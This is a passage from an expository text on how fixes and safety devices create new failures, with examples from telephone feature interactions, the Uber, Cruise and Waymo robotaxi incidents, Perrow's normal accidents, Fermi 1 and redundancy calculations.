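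A designer can rank the functions instead. If guiding ranks above dancing, the robot leaves for the bridge as soon as the count passes 50. This resembles a strict priority between objectives, but it ranks functions rather than results, so the robot will abandon its show even if a locked gate keeps it from helping anyone at the bridge.

The ranking also makes the robot switch back and forth between guiding and dancing. When the count drops to 50, the guiding function releases the legs and the dance resumes until one more person steps onto the bridge. The software could reduce this switching by waiting until the count has stayed above 50 for ten seconds, which would also filter out brief miscounts. But the robot would then start guiding ten seconds late whenever the bridge really was too full.

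Designers can also use *modes*, settings that determine which functions may run. In show mode, the park robot might dance and stop for obstacles but ignore the footbridge. Modes make a machine more predictable because fewer functions compete at any moment. But a function that is off in the current mode cannot respond to anything, however serious.

### Two features on a busy line

Telephone engineers have dealt with interfering functions for decades. In the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let them add features such as call forwarding to basic calling. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, written at AT&T, describes a feature as an increment of functionality, usually with a coherent purpose. A *feature interaction* is behavior that appears only when two features, each correct alone, operate together.

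The standard example, which *Feature Interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002) also uses, is a customer with two features for a busy line. Call waiting plays a tone during a conversation so that she can switch to the new caller. Call forwarding on busy sends the new caller to another number, such as a colleague's. An incoming call while she is talking triggers both features, but the call cannot wait on her line and go to her colleague at the same time.

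| Features switched on | What happens to the second call | Feature that does not work as described |
|---|---|---|
| Call waiting | She hears a tone | None |
| Call forwarding | It goes to her colleague | None |
| Both, call waiting ranked higher | She hears a tone | Call forwarding |
| Both, call forwarding ranked higher | It goes to her colleague | Call waiting |

An engineer who tests each feature alone will see only the top two rows, where both features pass. Repeating those tests won't reveal the fault, because it lies in how the features interact and appears only when both are on.

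Ranking the features makes the result predictable. Zave describes a system in which every feature for a busy line has an action, a condition that enables it, and a priority, and the switch carries out only the enabled action with the highest priority. The lower-ranked feature then does nothing, even though it is specified to act. Whether this is a fault depends on what the customer wants. Someone waiting for news from a hospital would want the tone, while someone on an important call might prefer the colleague to answer. The switch could also play the tone and forward the call if the customer ignores it for 15 seconds, but somebody has to consider the two features together to think of that.

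A system with *n* features has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could interfere, so 10 features give 45 pairs and 30 give 435. Adding a 31st feature creates 30 more pairs. Some faults may occur only when three features are active together, and 30 features form 4,060 groups of three. If a customer can switch each of the 30 features on or off, there are more than a billion possible combinations.

Even a complete test of one customer's line would miss some interactions, because the features involved can belong to different people and run in different parts of the network. Calder and colleagues give the example of a caller, A, whose phone blocks outgoing calls to C. A calls B, who is busy and forwards calls to C. If the call goes through, A's blocking has failed, and if it does not, B's forwarding has failed. Calder and colleagues conclude that there are generally too many scenarios for manual inspection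 or simple testing. Many researchers therefore used a quick filter to discard unlikely combinations, then studied the rest in detail, although few had published results on an industrial scale.

The way engineers describe systems makes interactions easy to overlook. Bredereke notes in *Feature Orientation Considered Harmful?* that adding features separately is attractive because nobody has to change the existing descriptions. This makes the features explicit but leaves their interactions implicit in the method for combining them. When the features come from competing companies, there may be nobody who can read all the descriptions. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2003) assume in *Hybrid solutions to the feature interaction problem* that such companies cannot or will not exchange information, so they propose a technique that works while the features are running. The park would have a similar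 problem if the maker of the dance routine and the security contractor kept their code secret.

Feature interactions can occur even when objectives do not conflict. In one of Zave's examples, Alice and Bob are working on an urgent project, and each activates a feature that will connect them as soon as both phones are free. Then both features try to call both phones at about the same time, and both fail. They wait for the same short time, try again and fail again, even though both phones are free. Making one feature wait slightly longer than the other would connect them.

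Some interactions between features are useful, but Zave complains that most research treats them all as bad. For example, one feature might let a doctor call patients from home while displaying her practice's number. If a patient calls back, another feature can use that number to find her wherever she is. Preventing every interaction would remove services that people want.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to be ready to take over. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on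 the crash, reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the vehicle's records.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the Volvo's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Traveling along the next lane |
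| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and traveling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; system detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
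| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the path; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of her, it also discarded the record of where she had been. Although she was walking steadily across the road, the system kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or traveling along the next lane. This looks like a feature interaction inside the perception software. Revising classifications and basing predictions on an object's history are each reasonable, but together they erased the evidence that she was crossing.

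When the system detected an emergency, it suppressed its own braking for one second, a delay Uber called *action suppression*. During that second the system verified the hazard and calculated another path, or the operator could take control, but no sound alerted her that the delay had begun. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme maneuvers.

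This was a conflict of objectives. When perception is unreliable, braking at every apparent hazard will sometimes cause unnecessary hard braking, but waiting will sometimes use up time the system needs to brake. Hard braking can be dangerous if another vehicle is following closely. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test vehicles in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test vehicle from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these collisions to false alarms.

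The system also limited how hard and how quickly it could brake. It defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 meters per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 meters per second cubed. If braking within these limits could still prevent the collision once the one-second delay ended, the system braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because the designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

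By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the Volvo was about 22 meters from the point of impact when the delay began. Immediate braking at 7 meters per second squared would have slowed it to about 18 mph by that point, instead of 39. But the system also limited how fast braking could build up. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level, and only 1.2 seconds remained. With the delay removed but this limit in place, the Volvo would probably still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph.

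The car also had a braking system that might have prevented the death. Volvo had equipped it with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were available in manual driving but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, leaving Uber's system in sole control. The companies told the NTSB that they had separated the systems this way for two reasons. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands.

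Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, since Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The NTSB also describes the pedestrian function as working at up to 43 mph, slightly below the test vehicle's speed when the simulated braking began. But even a partial reduction in speed would have been better than the actual impact at 39 mph.

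The changes after the crash suggest that the companies could have resolved the conflict between their braking systems earlier. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. These changes let Volvo's system stay on during automated driving. Uber also removed the one-second delay and told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. This does not show that the delay was unnecessary in Tempe, because Uber had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph by then.

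The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It blamed Uber's poor safety culture for several contributing factors, including inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. The Advanced Technologies Group had no safety division and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. This mattered because the car delayed braking, did not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and ran without Volvo's system, and in all three cases Uber relied on the same operator to intervene. Uber could have used a hazard analysis, which looks for ways that failures can combine, to examine what would happen if she was looking away.

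### San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet along a street in San Francisco. Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on its dealings with regulators and one by the engineering firm Exponent on the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines into an independent safety analysis. The technical report calls for some caution because its public version is heavily redacted and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) describes Exponent as a firm known for working with defendants. Koopman recommends assuming that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible.

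The woman was crossing against the signal and had stopped in the lane next to the robotaxi's. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with its left front wheel. The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting her, but about a twentieth of a second later it started moving again with her trapped underneath, and reached 7.7 mph.

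Cruise had programmed the car to choose its response to a collision partly by where the impact occurred. According to Exponent, a front impact would have led to an emergency stop. A side impact led to a less drastic maneuver, the *outermost lane stop*, which was meant to get the car out of active traffic. Just before the collision, the car's body hid all but the woman's raised leg from the lidar sensors that supplied this function, so the software placed her at the side of the car. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software did not accept the car's position as a suitable place to stop and moved it forward.

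In this account, perception was the main cause. Cruise's designers had already decided that the car should stay put when clearing the road conflicted with protecting a person in front of it. But the conflict remained, because the rule depended on locating the person immediately after a collision, when the sensors were least able to do so. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Koopman concludes from this that engineers must also look for *functional insufficiencies*, situations that a system cannot handle even though nothing in it has broken.

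Koopman places more weight on the decision to let the car move by itself after a collision. The car's recent data indicated that a vehicle had probably hit a pedestrian nearby and that the software had then lost track of her. He argues that the car should have needed permission from the remote assistance staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already dragging her. Waiting would have blocked the lane a little longer and given them a chance to keep the car stopped.

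The maneuver's goal may have made waiting look worse than it was. Engineers call a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash a *minimal risk condition*, but Koopman points out that such a state does not necessarily have the lowest possible risk. A car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to other drivers, but moving it is far more dangerous if someone is underneath. Earlier robotaxis had also drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking traffic in San Francisco. Koopman suggests that this criticism could have influenced the design, which seems plausible, but he offers no direct evidence.

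The dragging ended because of the car's hardware monitoring, a function unrelated to detecting people. The woman's legs made the left rear wheel turn differently from the others, and the software registered a malfunction and stopped the car. Without that stop, the pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, according to Quinn Emanuel.

Before the initial impact, the car's progress conflicted with caution even though its software had classified the woman correctly. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her entirely only by starting to brake 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane, and judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was walking across its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires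 drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

Cruise's organizational failures began before the crash. Koopman argues that it had removed human safety drivers too early, despite many incidents in which its cars had obstructed emergency crews. After the crash, a bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had information that the car had dragged the woman, but the company did not point this out when it briefed state and federal regulators. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show the regulators the full video, that internet problems had probably interfered, and that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

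California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. The chief executive later resigned, and according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its employees. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, was arguably the main reason the company had to shut down its operations. But better communication with regulators would not have prevented the dragging, which was over within nine seconds of the car hitting the woman.

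## What counts as a fix that creates a new failure

Uber's one-second delay and the rule that switched off Volvo's emergency braking were both repairs for known problems. A *fix* is a component, rule, training signal or human role that someone adds to remove a known deficiency. When something goes wrong after a fix, people easily blame the fix because it is the latest change. The blame is justified only if three conditions hold:

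- The fix addressed a deficiency that people already knew about.
- The new failure would not have happened without the fix.
- The new failure differs in kind from the original deficiency.

Suppose the imaginary park robot keeps backing into visitors, so the maker adds a function that stops its legs when anything comes within half a meter. This prevents the bumps, but on a busy afternoon the robot stops halfway across the footbridge and stays there, because the crowd it is holding up never moves far enough away. The blocked bridge meets all three conditions. The bumps were a known deficiency, the robot would have kept walking without the new function, and a blocked bridge is a different kind of problem from a bumped visitor.

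Other problems that follow the same fix don't count. If the robot still bumps toddlers who are too short for its sensors, the fix is incomplete, since those bumps happened before it too. If the loudspeaker burns out the same week but would have burned out anyway, that is a coincidence. Shows that run longer because the robot keeps stopping are harder to exclude, because they are a new problem caused by the fix. But if the managers expected slower shows and accepted them in exchange for fewer bumps, the delay is a trade-off, not a failure. The managers accepted only the effects they knew about, which did not include a blocked bridge.

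Real cases are less clear, mostly because nobody can rerun them without the fix. Uber's delay was meant to address needless braking, a known problem, and braking too late is a different kind of failure. But the car would probably have hit the woman in Tempe even without the delay, though more slowly. The rule that switched off Volvo's system is harder to judge. Volvo's favorable simulations assumed perfect sensors, but the proper comparison is with the car before the fix, when radar interference might have made the sensors unreliable.

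### Three older ideas

The sociologist Robert K. Merton described a much broader category in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. It covers the unforeseen results, both good and bad, of any deliberate action, whether or not the action was a repair. Merton also explained why people fail to foresee results. They may lack the knowledge, or assume that what worked before will work in a new setting. They may want the immediate result so much that they consider nothing else, or hold values that demand the action whatever follows. A public prediction can also change people's behavior in a way that makes the prediction false.

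A failure can meet the three-condition test whether or not anyone foresaw it. If one of the maker's engineers had warned about the footbridge and nobody had passed the warning on, the blocked bridge would still be a new failure.

The historian Edward Tenner used the term *revenge effects* for results of a technology that cancel part of its intended benefit. Merrill (1999), reviewing Tenner's 1996 book *Why Things Bite Back*, quotes his example of a cancer drug. If the drug causes baldness, that is not a revenge effect, but causing another equally deadly cancer is. Neither would count as a new failure under the three-condition test, because a second cancer is the same kind of harm as the first, and patients usually accept baldness in advance.

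Automatic security systems in Philadelphia come closer to meeting the test. By Tenner's figures, only 3,000 of the 157,000 calls from these systems over three years were real. Answering the false alarms took the equivalent of 58 full-time police officers, so the systems may have led to more crime elsewhere. More burglaries elsewhere would be the same problem in a new place, but tying up 58 officers with false alarms is a different kind of failure. Fluorocarbons meet the test more clearly. They were a remedy for exploding refrigerators, a serious problem in the 1920s, and later contributed to the depletion of the ozone layer, as Tenner explains in *Why Things Bite Back*, an Invention & Technology interview about his book.

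In *Why Things Bite Back*, Tenner sorts revenge effects into five types. *Rearranging* effects, for example, occur when air conditioning cools a building but heats the street outside, and *recongesting* effects occur when new capacity, such as a ring road, soon fills up. The book's reviewer in the *London Review of Books* enjoys the categories but finds no general mechanism behind them. He also objects that whether something is a revenge effect or a side effect depends on which intention one names. For example, if new equipment makes sport duller, that is a revenge effect only if the equipment was meant to make sport more exciting.

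The same objection applies to the requirement that a new failure differ in kind. A bumped visitor and a blocked bridge look different, but a manager who wanted to protect the maker could call both "crowd problems" and conclude that the fix was merely incomplete. The best defense is probably to write down the deficiency before installing the fix, in words as specific as "the robot walks into people behind it."

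The term *fixes that fail* comes from system dynamics, the study of how feedback and delays shape a system's behavior. It describes a loop in which a quick repair relieves a symptom but also starts a slower process that brings the symptom back, often worse. People then apply the same repair again. In The Systems Thinker's *Fixes that Fail*, Daniel Kim gives the example of covering a cash shortage with a credit card. Suppose someone is $100 short each month, borrows the whole shortage, and pays 2 percent monthly interest, also with borrowed money. The shortage grows to $102 in the second month and $200 by the thirty-sixth.

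Kim adds that when the harm is slow to appear, each round of borrowing looks like a success, and the person who arranged it may have been promoted before the shortage returns. He advises organizations caught in such a loop to judge results over a period at least three or four times as long as the delay. But the shortage that returns is the original one, so the loop alone does not produce a different kind of failure.

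| Idea | Must the result be a surprise? | Does a return of the old problem count? | Does a new kind of failure count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanticipated consequences (Merton) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revenge effects (Tenner) | Usually | Yes | If it cancels part of the benefit |
| Fixes that fail (system dynamics) | Usually | Yes, by definition | Only if it brings the old problem back |
| Three-condition test | No | No | Yes |

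### Honking robotaxis, 2024

In the summer of 2024, Waymo's robotaxis had a new function that honked when another vehicle backed up too close to them. According to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*, the company introduced it to help avoid low-speed collisions. Pena (2024), in *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess*, quotes Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, who said the company wanted to reduce even collisions that were not its cars' fault. On a street this makes sense, because a driver backing up can hear the horn and stop.

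Waymo also used a parking lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, next to apartment buildings, where its cars waited and recharged between rides. NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* reports that the cars began honking at one another there on July 28. One resident told CBS News that his neighbors said the noise peaked at around 4 a.m. The warnings were useless because the cars were empty. According to NBC Bay Area, Waymo essentially explained that each car did not recognize its neighbor as another Waymo, so it honked as it would at a human driver.

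The honking meets all three conditions. Low-speed collisions were a known deficiency, the cars would not have honked without the new function, and lost sleep is a different kind of harm from a dented bumper. Waymo might have replied that some noise was an accepted trade-off, but it told CBS News only that it "didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often" in its own lots. This suggests that it may have expected a few honks but not weeks of them. Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* (2024) quotes a company statement that the cars "may briefly honk" in parking lots. Randol White, who lived next door, disputed the word "briefly" because the honking happened multiple times a day, at all hours.

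Waymo then changed the software, by August 16 at the latest, when IoT World Today published *Waymo Self-Driving Taxis Get Software Update, Silences Honking* (2024). Sophia Tung, a software engineer who livestreamed the lot from her building, described the next few days in The Verge's *Waymo's robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*. On the first night after the update, several cars missed the lot, entered a cul-de-sac beside her building, backed up behind one another and honked. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars, and a couple of quiet days followed. Then so many cars returned at once that a line formed in the street. One reversed, the next honked and reversed too, and so on down the line. The Verge dates this to Sunday, August 18, while Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports honking at 4 a.m. on the Saturday.

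| Event | Fix that came before it | Known deficiency | Would not have happened without the fix? | Different in kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honking in the lot | Horn function | Low-speed collisions | Yes | Yes |
| Honking in the cul-de-sac | First software update | Honking in the lot | No evidence of this | No |
| Honking in the street | First update, closure of the cul-de-sac | Honking near the apartments | No evidence of this | No |

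The honking outside the lot therefore shows that the first update was incomplete, not that it created a new failure. The same function was making the same noise near the same apartments. It had also set off chain reactions before the update, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes them inside the lot during the first weeks. The update may have sent the cars into the cul-de-sac, and closing the cul-de-sac may have lengthened the line in the street. No source confirms either, and even if both happened, the residents' complaint would have been the same.

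On Monday, August 19, Nihalani joined Tung's livestream to apologize. NBC Bay Area reported that Waymo had by then released "a couple of software fixes" that kept the cars from honking in and around the lot. The number of updates is unclear, since NewsNation counts at least two before the weekend's honking. The final correction seems to have worked at first, but the evidence covers only one night. Tung told Pena that there had been no honking on Sunday night.

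If the correction silences the horn near the lot, a human driver there could back into a Waymo that gives no warning, though no source reports such a collision. Whether that collision would count as a new failure under the test depends on which fix an investigator is examining. It would be new if the fix is the correction, which was meant to stop the honking, but if the fix is the horn function itself, it would be the original problem coming back. Waymo said the function was "working great in the city" but gave no figures for the collisions it had prevented, so nobody outside the company could weigh that benefit against the lost sleep.

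### How a fix produces a different failure

Waymo had designed the horn function for streets, where another vehicle seldom reverses toward a car and, when one does, its driver can react. The trouble began when the function ran in a parking lot, where driverless cars maneuvered close together through the night. The park could make the same mistake with the robot's security link, which alerts the guards when somebody falls. In the plaza, a fall usually means that a visitor needs help. But if the managers station the robot beside an ice rink in December, where people fall every few minutes, the guards will spend the evening walking to and from the rink, leaving the gates unattended.

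The problem was worse because the other cars were also Waymos. A single Waymo among human-driven cars would have honked now and then, but when every car has the same function, one car's response can trigger the next car's. In a line of ten cars that all react as Tung described, one reversal can produce nine honks and up to nine more reversals. Testing one car will not reveal this, just as testing one telephone feature will not reveal its conflict with another. The difference is that here the function interacts with copies of itself.

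A natural remedy is to let the cars recognize each other, a feature Waymo told Pena it would love to have. Recognition could help with gridlock as well as honking. After a later power cut in San Francisco, Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that the gridlock may be hard to clear if the software treats each car as independent.

Suppose the park buys three more robots, and the maker tries to solve the footbridge problem by having each robot step back from anything that comes too close. A robot on its own does this well. At the end of a show, the four robots line up on a stage, and a child runs up to the first, which steps back toward the second. Each robot behind it then steps back in turn, and the fourth steps off the edge.

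A fix can also hide a warning sign. Say the robot stumbles whenever a knee motor is wearing out, and the park's mechanic knows to replace the motor after a stumble or two. The stumbles alarm visitors, so the maker adds balance software that corrects them. The robot now walks smoothly on a failing motor until the knee gives way mid-dance. The software did not damage the motor, but it removed the stumbles that would have prompted the mechanic to replace it.

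People can lose a warning sign without any new software, by changing what counts as a problem. The Systems Thinker describes a motorcycle factory that plans for 95 percent of its machines to run the first time off the assembly line but often manages only 90. Lowering the target to 90 makes the plans more reliable, but it also makes the poor performance normal, so nobody acts on it anymore. Silencing the horns in San Francisco might have caused a similar loss, because Tung had noticed that the honking increased when cars bunched up or a line spilled into the street. The loss would have been small, since Waymo presumably had better ways to detect a traffic jam than complaints from neighbors.

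People may take more risks because they feel protected. Tenner told Invention & Technology that early buyers of cars with antilock brakes tended to be risk-taking drivers, who relied on the brakes to drive faster and in more dangerous conditions and might have had more accidents as a result. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't separate the brakes' effect on driving from the possibility that reckless drivers were more likely to buy them. Some theorists claim that people always adjust their behavior to keep their risk at the same level, an idea called *risk homeostasis*. Tenner does not endorse it, according to the London Review of Books.

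Extra risk-taking often fails the three-condition test because it tends to bring back the harm that the fix was meant to prevent. Suppose the robot's cameras halve the chance that an unattended child gets lost, but three times as many parents then leave their children unattended. Fifty percent more children get lost than before, but this isn't a new failure, because children already got lost in the park. The failure would be new only if the false sense of security exposed people to a different harm. For example, the managers might trust the robot enough to send the evening guards home, and a fire might then start behind the snack bar. The robot would send no alert, because its software recognizes only fights, falls and lost children.

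The people a fix is meant to stop can also adapt. Tenner suggests that if car alarms make parked cars hard to steal, some thieves may instead take cars from their drivers at gunpoint. That would be a worse crime than the one the alarms prevent, though he gives no figures.

Sometimes a fix causes no trouble until engineers build other parts on top of it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google describe the *correction cascade*. A team has a model for one problem and needs a model for a slightly different one. Instead of training a new model, the team trains a small correction that adjusts the old model's output. This is quick, but the correction depends on the old model. Another team may add a correction to the correction, and so on.

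The park robot's crowd counter could develop a cascade in two steps. People on the footbridge overlap in the picture, so the counter reports only 40 when 50 are there, and the contractor multiplies the count by 1.25. Later, reflections from the evening lanterns make the corrected count too high, so another contractor multiplies it by 0.9 after dark. Both corrections work, and the robot leaves its show and goes to the bridge when more than 50 people are on it.

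Then the maker improves the counter, which now reports 50 people as 50 by day and by night, but leaves the corrections in place. With 41 people on the bridge in daylight, the corrected count is just over 51, and the robot abandons its show for no reason. After dark, it does so with 45 people. The robot's original deficiency was overlooking crowds, and its new failure is responding to crowds that are not there. The improvement exposed this failure, but the failure could not have happened without the corrections.

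The park could restore the old, less accurate counter or rework both corrections at once. Sculley and colleagues call this situation an *improvement deadlock*, because making one component more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend giving the original model enough information to tell the cases apart, so it can learn the corrections itself, or accepting the cost of a separate model. For the park, that would mean training the counter on pictures of the footbridge by day and by lantern light, or buying a second counter for the bridge. The paper draws on engineers' experience and does not measure how common such cascades are.

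## Safety devices that cause accidents

The corrections to the park's crowd counter did no harm until somebody improved the counter, but a part added for safety can cause an accident directly. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that people should expect this in some systems, a view he formed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

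Perrow's argument begins with two properties of a system. A system has *interactive complexity* if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is *tightly coupled* if a change in one part rapidly changes others, which leaves little time to step in. A row of falling dominoes is tightly coupled but simple, because anyone can see which one will fall next. Perrow thought nuclear plants have both properties.

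Small failures happen in every large system. If the system is interactively complex, some of them will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw. If it is also tightly coupled, the damage will spread before operators work out what is happening. Perrow called the result a *system accident*, or normal accident. Such accidents may be rare, but he considered them unavoidable in such systems.

The usual response to accidents is to add alarms, backups and automatic shutdowns. But these devices make the system more complex, because they can fail and they have connections to other parts. An automatic shutdown can also tighten the coupling, because it acts on other equipment before anyone has time to think. Perrow notes that tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown at Chernobyl. He concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

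In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011), Dulac, Marais and Leveson find his case against backups compelling but reject this conclusion. They argue that backups are only one way to make a system safer, and among the least effective. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless connections, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. The park could give its robot foam hands, which would soften a blow without adding anything that could misfire. Engineers also don't have to predict every accident, since lifeboats help passengers whatever made the ship sink.

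This objection seems right, because an argument about added devices cannot show that every safety measure is self-defeating. The objection helps less when the system cannot work without the hazard. A reactor needs fuel that can overheat, so its designers will probably always want some protective equipment.

### The loose plates at Fermi 1

Perrow's best-known example of a harmful safety device comes from Fermi 1, a reactor in Michigan cooled by liquid sodium. According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), somebody worried late in the design that in a meltdown, molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the reactor and restart the nuclear chain reaction. The designers therefore added six wedge-shaped metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with thin liners of zirconium, a metal with a high melting point.

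In 1966 two of the liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up to the underside of the core, where they blocked the coolant. *Meltdown Proof* (Lochbaum, 2013) reports that later calculations and experiments suggested flow through two fuel assemblies had fallen by about 97 percent. Nearly 40 percent of one assembly melted, and about a quarter of the other. The operators shut the reactor down by hand after radiation alarms went off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports in *Fermi* that there was no abnormal release to the environment and that the plant restarted three years and nine months later.

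The case meets the three-condition test, although the deficiency may never have existed. The liners were meant to manage molten fuel after a complete loss of coolant flow. Engineers later decided that such a loss was impossible, and they did not put the liners back.

Fermi 1 supports Perrow's claim that safety devices can cause accidents, but it is weaker evidence that such accidents are unavoidable. Lochbaum argues that the designers could have prevented this one by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. The operators also had months of warning, a long time for a supposedly tightly coupled system. The sodium leaving some fuel assemblies was 20 to 25 percent hotter than expected in June, and 40 to 47 percent hotter in August.

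In Perrow's defense, the warnings were hard to interpret, and a longer delay helps only if somebody uses it to find the right explanation. The staff suspected faulty thermometers and moved some of the fuel to check. On the day of the shutdown, the operators saw that the control rods were further out of the core than they should have been at that power. Lochbaum explains that the reactor needed the rods further out to keep running because part of the core had already melted, but nobody in the control room knew that.

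### How many safety devices are enough?

Another safety device helps only if it removes more danger than it adds. Suppose the park robot has a 0.01 probability of seriously injuring a visitor by walking into them during a season. The maker can fit emergency stops, each of which fails one time in ten. Each stop also has a 0.0005 probability of causing a serious injury itself, for example by locking the robot's legs in mid-step so that it falls on somebody.

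With *n* stops, the total risk is about 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ + 0.0005*n*. (Adding the two parts counts a season with both kinds of injury twice, but the difference is tiny.)

| Emergency stops | Robot walks into a visitor | A stop causes the injury | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.00151 |

The first stop removes 0.009 of the original risk and the second removes 0.0009, both more than the 0.0005 that each stop adds. The third removes only 0.00009, so it makes the robot more dangerous. Still, a robot with three stops is far safer than a robot with none. If the maker could cut the risk that each stop adds to 0.00005, the third would lower the total risk from 0.0002 to 0.00016.

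These figures hold only if the stops fail independently, meaning that the second stop still fails only one time in ten when the first has failed. A shared cause of failure breaks this assumption. For example, if all the stops use cameras, low evening sun could blind them all at once. If glare causes half of a single stop's failures, a second camera cannot help with that half, and if it causes all of them, the extra stops provide no added protection.

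| Emergency stops | Total risk, independent failures | Half of failures from glare | All failures from glare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 2 | 0.0011 | 0.00153 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.00151 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |

If half of the failures are shared, even the second stop does slightly more harm than good. A bumper switch that works by touch would be a better second device than another camera, because sunlight does not affect it.

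The sum also leaves out Perrow's main worry, that devices will interfere with one another. If every pair of stops added 0.0005 of risk, two independent stops would have a total risk of 0.0016, again worse than one. The maker might be able to measure how often one stop fails, but would find it much harder to estimate the risk from a combination that nobody has thought of.

### Sagan on redundancy

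Engineers say a system has *redundancy* when it has more than one means of doing the same job. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce. He gave three reasons, which also apply to machines and organizations.

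Adding backup parts can make a system less safe if the failure of one part can destroy the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of a jet whose engines sometimes explode or catch fire when they fail, destroying the other engines too. Sagan assumes that this happens in 40 percent of engine failures. If each engine has a 1 percent chance of failing over some period and the plane can fly on one, the chance of losing all power is 1 percent with one engine, 0.8 percent with two and 1.2 percent with three. Sagan says that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave its long-range 777 two engines instead of three or more.

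A common cause can also come from outside the engines. Dulac and colleagues describe a three-engine Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in every engine because mechanics had left the sealing rings off all three oil plugs. Yellman (2006) distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures with a common external cause. The two kinds need different remedies. A shield between engines might contain an explosion, but it would not help with missing sealing rings. Having different mechanics service each engine might help with those. Yellman also thinks an earlier article in the same journal, apparently Sagan's, overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy.

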